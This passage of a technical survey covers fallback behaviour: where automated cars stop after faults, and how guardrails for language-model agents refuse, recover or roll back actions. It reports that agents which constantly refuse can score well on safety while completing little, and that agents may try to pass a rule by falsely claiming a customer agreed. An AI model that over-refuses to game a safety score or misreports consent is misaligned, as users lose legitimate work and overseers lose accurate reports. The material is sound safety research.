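The argument against a strict minimum standard for stopping places is that no place suits every failure. The British Standards Institution ranks stopping places by risk, from designated parking areas (lowest) to lane stops that block all traffic (highest). García and colleagues explain that the institution assesses the manoeuvre and the final position together because a damaged car also has to reach its stopping place.

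In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) describe what can go wrong when a remote operator tries to move a stationary car from a motorway lane to the shoulder. The connection may drop halfway, or the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane. Drivers who have got used to the stationary car may also be confused when it starts to move.

A fixed ranking fails because the safer choice depends on traffic, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that driving a damaged car to the shoulder has a 5% chance of causing a crash, and that one approaching driver in 1,000 fails to notice a stopped car in time. If all crashes are equally bad and 20 cars a minute use the lane, staying in the lane becomes riskier than moving after about two and a half minutes. With one car a minute, it takes more than 50 minutes. If help is ten minutes away, the car should drive to the shoulder on the busy road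 but stay in the lane on the quiet one.

Smith does not propose a rule that orders every car to reach the shoulder, though this is a strong argument against one. He wants the car without sensors to stop in its lane, because that is the best it can do, and the stop to be recorded as a failure of the driving system. The record does not have to imply blame.

The concern about incentives is harder to dismiss. If regulators penalised each recorded failure, a manufacturer might program its cars to try to reach the shoulder when they should stop immediately. Regulators could reduce this incentive by judging whether the car should have had better backup equipment, instead of penalising the stop itself.

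#### Leaving a bad position

A poor stopping place matters less if someone can soon move the car. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* lets a fully automated vehicle leave its minimal risk condition only after a self-check or an operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before the car resumes its trip. Kröger and Brettin, who describe both rules, found no detailed requirements for what should happen after the stop, especially when the fault is still there.

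In Germany, a remote operator may suggest another manoeuvre if the car requests one, and the car carries it out if its own system accepts it. In Switzerland, if the system cannot move the car away, only a driver at the scene may move it.

These rules make it less likely that a car will drive off into danger, but they also make it depend on people, who may be slow to respond when a whole fleet stops at once. The rules might not have prevented the Cruise dragging incident, because that car had stopped only briefly and had not yet reached its final stopping position.

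Kröger and Brettin compiled nearly 30 possible reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre. For five of them, groups of up to eight experts drew trees of yes-or-no questions in two brainstorming sessions to explore how events might unfold. In most of the cases, the car could reach a minimal risk condition, but on many paths it then returned temporarily to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective system. The trees don't include probabilities, so they don't show how often an operator might face each situation.

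### Keeping cars off roads without a safe stop

Kröger and Brettin also suggest dealing with the problem before a fault occurs. If stopping in some area would leave the car in an unacceptable position, the car should perhaps not drive there, even if it can otherwise handle the area. Its makers would exclude such areas from its operational design domain.

This is nearly the same test a safety filter applies, where entering the road is the action and stopping after a fault is the backup. The suggestion is closer to the full formal condition than any adopted rule, but it is only a point for discussion, and Kröger and Brettin leave open how much risk is acceptable.

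No car can meet the condition for every possible fault. If the steering and drive fail together in the middle lane of a motorway, the car will stop near where it is. A usable rule would have to specify the faults after which a car must still be able to reach a safe place, just as a filter's proof specifies a bound on the disturbances.

Applied strictly, such a rule would close many bridges, tunnels and elevated roads to automated cars unless someone built places to stop.

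#### Refuge lanes and safe harbours

García and colleagues propose two kinds of stopping place for motorways. An *emergency refuge lane* is a row of parking slots on the far side of the hard shoulder. A *safe harbour* is a small car park inside an interchange, behind a barrier.

| Place | Dimensions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard shoulder | Must be wide enough and free of obstacles | Traffic passes right next to the car |
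| Emergency refuge lane | Slots at least 13 m long and 2.5 m wide (3 m recommended), with tapers of at least 8 m at both ends | No barrier, few slots |
| Safe harbour | Stalls about 2.5 by 4.55 m, angled at 60 to 70 degrees, along an aisle at least 10 m from the carriageway | Fits only at interchanges |

To find the slot length, García and colleagues had three people drive their own cars along a simulated shoulder and pull in ahead of a parked car. Each driver did this ten times each at 10, 20 and 30 km/h. The longest car needed an average of 12.9 m at 30 km/h, which led to the recommended 13 m. But the standard deviation for that car was about 0.7 m, so a good share of its stops at that speed must have needed more than 13 m. They add that cars with serious sensor faults may need longer slots.

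The size of a safe harbour depends mainly on the distance between the exit ramp and the next entrance ramp. With tight ramps of 50 m radius, a distance of 125 m leaves room for 12 stalls, 150 m for 30 and 250 m for 100. Building a safe harbour is not advised at 125 m, because a refuge lane would hold about seven cars anyway.

The rules do not set a distance between refuge lanes, although this determines how far a damaged car has to drive. If refuges are 2 km apart, a car travelling at 30 km/h that has just passed one needs four minutes to reach the next. Refuges at that spacing would cover only faults that leave the car able to steer, brake and detect its surroundings for four minutes. The hard shoulder remains the fallback for anything worse, so refuge lanes cannot replace it.

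Nobody has tested these design concepts with automated traffic, and the driving tests covered only passenger cars with human drivers. Many design standards also forbid extra entrances along interchange ramps. García and colleagues acknowledge that the demand for stopping places is unknown. A snowstorm could send every automated car on a motorway to the refuges at once, and cars that arrived after a refuge was full could not stop there.

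### Letting people tell the car where to go

A car can also stop in a place that is safe for its passengers but blocks an ambulance. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 publicly reported cases and problems, mostly involving robotaxis, and sorts them by whether perception, planning or control seemed to be at fault.

In 2026, a driverless car in Austin stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered it away by hand. In 2024, several driverless cars in Austin pulled over during severe weather, as designed, but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

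They conclude that cars should understand gestures, spoken instructions and signs of authority such as uniforms, and should accept guidance from remote workers. A stopped car could then move when a police officer told it to, so it would not have to choose a stopping place that nobody will ever need. The UN duty to respond to road-safety agents is similar, although the proposed guidance lets manufacturers meet it through remote staff or by allowing the officer to drive the car.

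The cases show that these problems occur, but not how often. News reports and public hearings mostly cover stops that caused trouble, and people outside the company have difficulty establishing why a vehicle stopped. Not every case involves a badly chosen stop. In one, a food-delivery vehicle got in the way of a fire engine, and in another, a car drove at night without headlights. Better communication also doesn't help when a car's computer has shut down, and a car that obeys spoken instructions needs some way to tell a police officer from a prankster.

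### Steering round the obstacle instead of stopping

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) covers a case where the car has no room to stop. A truck pulls out at a T-junction and blocks the main road. The approaching car can brake, swerve through the remaining gap or, if grip is poor, drift through it in a controlled slide. If it cannot avoid the truck, it tries to make the impact less severe.

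They first used two established hazard analysis methods to list what could go wrong, such as swerving too late or unnecessarily. From this list they built a model of how the emergency can develop and used it to generate 1,880 simulations with different speeds, road friction and times to collision.

Evasive steering avoided the collision in 81% of cases and reduced the average impact speed to 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone. Stopping and steering through the gap were about equally difficult at this junction, so there were few conditions (1.9% of the feasible combinations) in which the car could make the crash less severe but not avoid it.

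The result fits the earlier example in which the car could still swerve when it was too late to brake.

The simulations assume that the car's sensors correctly locate the car, the truck and the road lines, which failed sensors cannot do. The results come from one type of junction and simplified models of the car and the crash. Arab and colleagues report that their tests covered 100% of the hazards and parameter ranges, but they defined those hazards and ranges themselves. A swerve that avoids the truck may still take the car into oncoming traffic, and if the manoeuvre damages the car, it still needs somewhere to stop.

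## Refusing or pausing as the fallback of a language-model agent

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses the actions and other software carries them out, for example by querying a database, making a payment or sending a command to a machine. Developers often add a filter, called a *guardrail*, that classifies each output and blocks it if it looks harmful. The fallback is then to refuse, or to pause until somebody answers. Whether this is safe depends on the situation, just as the safety of a stopped car depends on the traffic around it.

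### When a refusal is safe

A refusal is a sound fallback only if the agent has left nothing half-finished and the situation is not getting worse on its own. A chatbot that declines to explain how to build a bomb meets both conditions.

Refusing or pausing can also cause harm. An agent that has deleted records from one database but not yet written them to another may lose them if it stops. If an agent starts a conveyor belt and then refuses to send further commands, the belt keeps moving. If a subscription renews at midnight and an agent refuses at 11:50 to cancel it until the customer confirms, the contract renews unless the customer replies in time.

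In the last case, a pause would have been fine earlier in the day. If the customer takes up to eight hours to reply, the agent can use asking her as its fallback only until 4 p.m. After that, it needs a fallback that works without her. The time left is part of the state, just as the queue for remote workers was in the San Francisco example.

### Training a guardrail to recover

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that a guardrail for agents should work like a safety filter and include a recovery policy. They define its parts as follows:

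- The *state* is the true state of the world, such as a car's position or a bank balance. The agent never sees it directly and works from an encoding of its recent observations and actions.
- An *action* is a text of limited length, which software or a person turns into a change in the world.
- *Failure* is an outcome, such as a collision or an empty account, whatever the text that led to it. As before, a margin ℓ measures how far away it is.

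Each action has a safety value, which is the Hamilton-Jacobi value described earlier, applied to text. The guardrail allows an action if its value is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest value, so one network provides both the test and the fallback.

To learn this value, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning in simulators. The model's score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) serves as that token's safety value. Training for safety alone can turn a model's text into gibberish, so they restricted its choices to tokens that were plausible under the original model. The resulting guardrail, ReGuard, needs no access to the inner workings of the agent it supervises.

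#### Driving without brakes

In the main test, an agent steers a simulated car past two obstacles, using only a written description of the scene. At each step it chooses left, straight or right. The car's speed is constant, so the agent cannot stop it by refusing to answer. Pandya and colleagues first let each recovery policy drive the whole way.

| Recovery policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
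|---|---|---|
| Trained on the exact state instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning, no training for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no training for the task | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the policy that knew the exact state, so the text contained most of what a driver needed. The comparison provides little evidence of what newer language models could do without special training.

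ReGuard's weak point is the test that decides when to intervene. The test detected only 56% of the actions after which ReGuard's own recovery policy would have failed. A filter that misses such actions lets the system enter states where the fallback no longer works.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to supervise other language models and compared it with LlamaGuard, a flag-and-block classifier that they retrained for driving. When LlamaGuard flagged an action, the simulation ended, although a real car would have kept moving. Ending the simulation gave LlamaGuard the lowest failure rate, but cars reached the goal no more often than they did without a guardrail.

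Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard hardly helped, even one that succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. LlamaGuard had learned to flag only actions that cause a failure at the next step, and by then it was often too late to swerve. The naive filter in the first section also acted too late, letting the car coast to 10 m from the obstacle.

#### A shopping cart and a driver

In another test, the agent must bring a shopping cart under $50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. Suppose the cart holds five items at $20 and three at $16, for a total of $148. Refusing to act would leave the total at $148, while removing the five $20 items would bring it down to $48. If the agent removes a $16 item first, the total falls, but the lowest total it can still reach is $52, so the cart has left the viability kernel with four removals remaining.

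ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. The model that ReGuard was trained from succeeded with five, but a difference of two carts is weak evidence.

In the last test, the guardrail could only advise a driver, played by another language model. One version of the driver was stubborn and did the opposite of any advice that did not sound urgent. ReGuard's interventions raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2% with the ordinary driver and from 26.4% to 41.6% with the stubborn one. The prompt already gave ReGuard the correct steering choice, so the test measured how well it persuaded the driver more than how well it judged the situation. With the stubborn driver, 57.1% of runs still failed, so a fallback that relies on a person to act can fail even when its advice is right.

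### What is left of the proof

The proof in the first section covered two cases, and learning affects them differently.

When the filter refuses, the backup continues a run that would have ended safely anyway. This argument uses only the true behaviour of the system, so it holds even if the filter's own model is wrong. Mootz and colleagues prove it for any backup that depends only on the state, including a learned one. But it assumes the system is still in a recoverable state, which depends on the filter's earlier approvals.

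The classical proof assumes that the filter's check is exact when it approves an action. A calibrated learned check leaves a small risk at every step, as the first section described. The bound on this risk assumes that the dangerous actions encountered in use resemble those in the calibration data. In the experiments by Mootz and colleagues, the calibration data came from random actions, which differ from those a planner chooses.

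A filter that relies on a learned failure test also cannot avoid kinds of failure that the test does not detect. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, point out that even a perfectly computed safety value assures safety only relative to the training data. Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for ReGuard, though they note that statistical calibration could add one afterwards.

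### Filters that work from images

Nakamura and colleagues wanted to prevent failures that are hard to write down as a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. Their filter replaces the equations of motion with a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images and predicts how the compressed state changes after each action. A classifier trained on labelled images replaces the margin ℓ.

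They first tested the filter on a simulated car whose exact kernel they could compute. When started from 250 recoverable states, the car stayed safe in 240 with this filter and in 246 with a learned filter that read the exact state. In a task with toppling blocks, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

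Nakamura and colleagues then tested the filter on a real robot arm, which lifted an open bag of sweets under a policy trained on bad examples. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, but about a quarter of the runs still had spills.

A world model trained on incomplete data can make the filter too cautious. When a car's training data contained no right turns, its filter rejected states from which only a right turn would have avoided an obstacle. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes the more dangerous error, in which a world model hallucinates in unfamiliar situations and the robot fails.

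The encoding can also discard information about the danger. Mootz and colleagues put a block in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball and the fallback was to brake. They compared three encodings, calibrating the filters to accept about 2% of all dangerous actions.

| Encoding | Safe actions refused | Dangers caused by the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
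| World model also trained on safety labels | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The camera showed the block, but the world model's encoding barely represented it. Although the model's filter met the 2% target on average, it missed one kind of hazard far more often. These results come from only one maze, but they are a good reason to measure errors separately for each hazard.

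Other work changes how such a filter receives its rules or makes its corrections. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify what to avoid with an image while the robot is running. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025) explain that a learned value may not suit gradual correction with a barrier function, because training on the safety policy alone leaves the value inaccurate for the nominal policy's actions, where a gradual filter needs it to be accurate.

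In *Predictive Semantic Safety*, Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, only to forecast hazards. The model might predict that a loose ceiling lamp will fall. The filter then tests a fixed backup manoeuvre against the predicted positions. In simulation, a four-legged robot stayed safe in 99.3% of episodes, compared with 43.3% for a backup barrier function that used only objects' current positions. This design keeps more of the classical proof because it still tests an explicit backup. Its safety claim covers only listed objects whose motion the robot does not influence.

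### Keeping a way back

Designers can also keep a fallback available by making actions reversible. A database groups changes into a *transaction*, which it either *commits* as a whole or *rolls back* as if nothing had happened. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced *sagas* for long jobs. Each step in a saga has a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

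In the first section's terms, the compensations are the backup policy and the state before the job started is the terminal set. A filter may approve a step if the compensations would still restore that state afterwards. It may approve an irreversible step only if the agent can safely stop after it or is certain to be able to finish the job.

*GoEX* (2024), an early design for running language-model agents, has people judge the results after the agent has acted instead of approving each action beforehand, so they need a way to undo mistakes. For example, the software could keep a copy of an email before deleting it. Users could also require a group of operations to succeed or fail as a whole.

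Several later systems can undo an agent's actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which prepares compensating actions when it builds a workflow, and STRATUS, which records executed actions so that an "undo agent" can reverse them. *POLAR* criticizes both because people can audit their rollback only after execution. This is a serious weakness for a safety filter, which must verify that rollback works before it approves an action. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) lists AgentRewind, which returns a long run to an earlier checkpoint.

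How much can be undone depends on the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always remove recent entries from an agent's context, but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the world. *Task-State Governance* (2026) uses similar categories and marks irreversible steps so that users do not think they can be undone.

| Type of action | Example | What an undo achieves |
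|---|---|---|
| No change | Reading a record | Nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Ticking a box in an unsent form | Restores the earlier state exactly |
| Compensable | Sending a mistaken notification | A second message corrects it, but people may have acted on the first |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a record | Nothing |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation for actions that have no compensating action. It also warns that rolling back one agent's actions may require coordination with other agents. If one agent credits $100 to an empty account and another spends it, reversing the credit leaves the account overdrawn.

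Rollback is still rare. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of it in only 27 of 435 works, and reversing effects outside the agent was even rarer. *ChronoMem* (2026), for example, restores an agent's memory but does not undo what the agent did to other services.

### Moving records between two databases

Suppose an agent has to move 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one while customers keep using the service. For each batch of 500, it reads the records into working memory, deletes them from the old database, then writes them to the new one.

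| Where the agent stops | Where the batch is stored | Effect of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | Old database | No data lost |
| Between the deletion and the write | Working memory only | 500 records lost when the program ends |
| After the write | New database | No data lost |

If a user asks an agent to move 500 records, a guardrail might allow the agent to delete the originals because the deletion is part of the move, and then block it from writing the copies because they contain bank details. The records would then be lost. The guardrail should refuse the deletion instead, while the originals still exist.

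If the agent writes each batch to the new database before deleting it from the old one, stopping halfway loses no records but can still do harm. After eight batches, 4,000 customers are only in the new database, and a service that still reads the old one cannot find them.

A commit point makes it safe for the agent to stop during a database migration. The agent copies all the records and deletes nothing, while the service keeps using the old database. A log collects the changes customers make in the meantime, and the agent applies them to the copy. Once the two databases match, the agent changes a single setting, which switches the service to the new one. The agent can stop at any time before or after this switch because the service is using a complete database in both cases.

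To avoid losing last-second changes, the service has to block new changes for a few seconds around the switch. If the agent pauses during those seconds, the block stays in place and customers can't save anything. A timer should therefore lift the block without the agent's help, just as Auto GCAS works without help from the pilot.

Going back also becomes harder after the switch, because new changes exist only in the new database and simply switching back would lose them. Deleting the old records is irreversible, so it should wait until nobody needs them.

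### Where the rules and the model come from

All of this assumes that a designer can define failure and predict the effects of actions. In a shopping task, failure can be defined as going over budget, but nobody has agreed on a constraint set for "sort out my emails", and no simulator reliably predicts how the recipients will react. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agent tasks lack a suitable simulator.

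One response is to let a language model predict the consequences. *SafePred* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, and finds that the guardrail's effectiveness is limited by the quality of its reasoning and of the written safety policy.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested predictive guardrails with four agents. In digital office tasks, a compulsory check raised every agent's safety score but used about 6.3 times as many tokens. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose for one agent and fell for the other three. Forecasts also tended to be less reliable further ahead.

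When Zhao and colleagues inverted the forecasts for one agent, its safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1 out of 100, but its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets little done probably has fewer chances to break a rule, so an agent that constantly refuses can score well on safety. These guardrails also lack recursive feasibility. They return a blocked action to the agent for revision, but nothing ensures that an acceptable revision exists.

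The objection has a better answer in narrow tool environments, because designers can list the tools and write down the rules. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives 45 formal rules for 43 tools in simulated customer service for shops, airlines and telecoms companies. Its checker, LeanGuard, reads the database, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule just by claiming that a customer has agreed.

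Agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the checker and none with it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the checker only refused, and to 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The drop to 70.9% was not statistically significant. Refusal is usually a sound fallback here because it leaves the order or booking unchanged.

Refusing an action does not complete the task. Even with hints, agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action in only 9.1% of refusals, though many of the other refused actions should never have gone ahead. Sankar and colleagues searched recorded runs for small corrections to refused calls. Of 252 refusals caused by wrong values, such as a refund to the wrong payment method, the search found a provably permitted alternative for 88.

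The approach is limited because LeanGuard cannot model the effects of some general-purpose tools, such as general shell commands. Calls to such tools made up 13% of those it stopped during attacks in a separate security test, where agents had permission only to read data. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

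LeanGuard's rules concern the present state and past events, so it does not check whether a safe action will exist later. A designer can write rules by hand to keep one available. For the database move, a rule could forbid deleting any record unless the history includes a verified copy in the new database. The checker then does not need to predict later states, because the designer has already worked out where the agent can safely stop.
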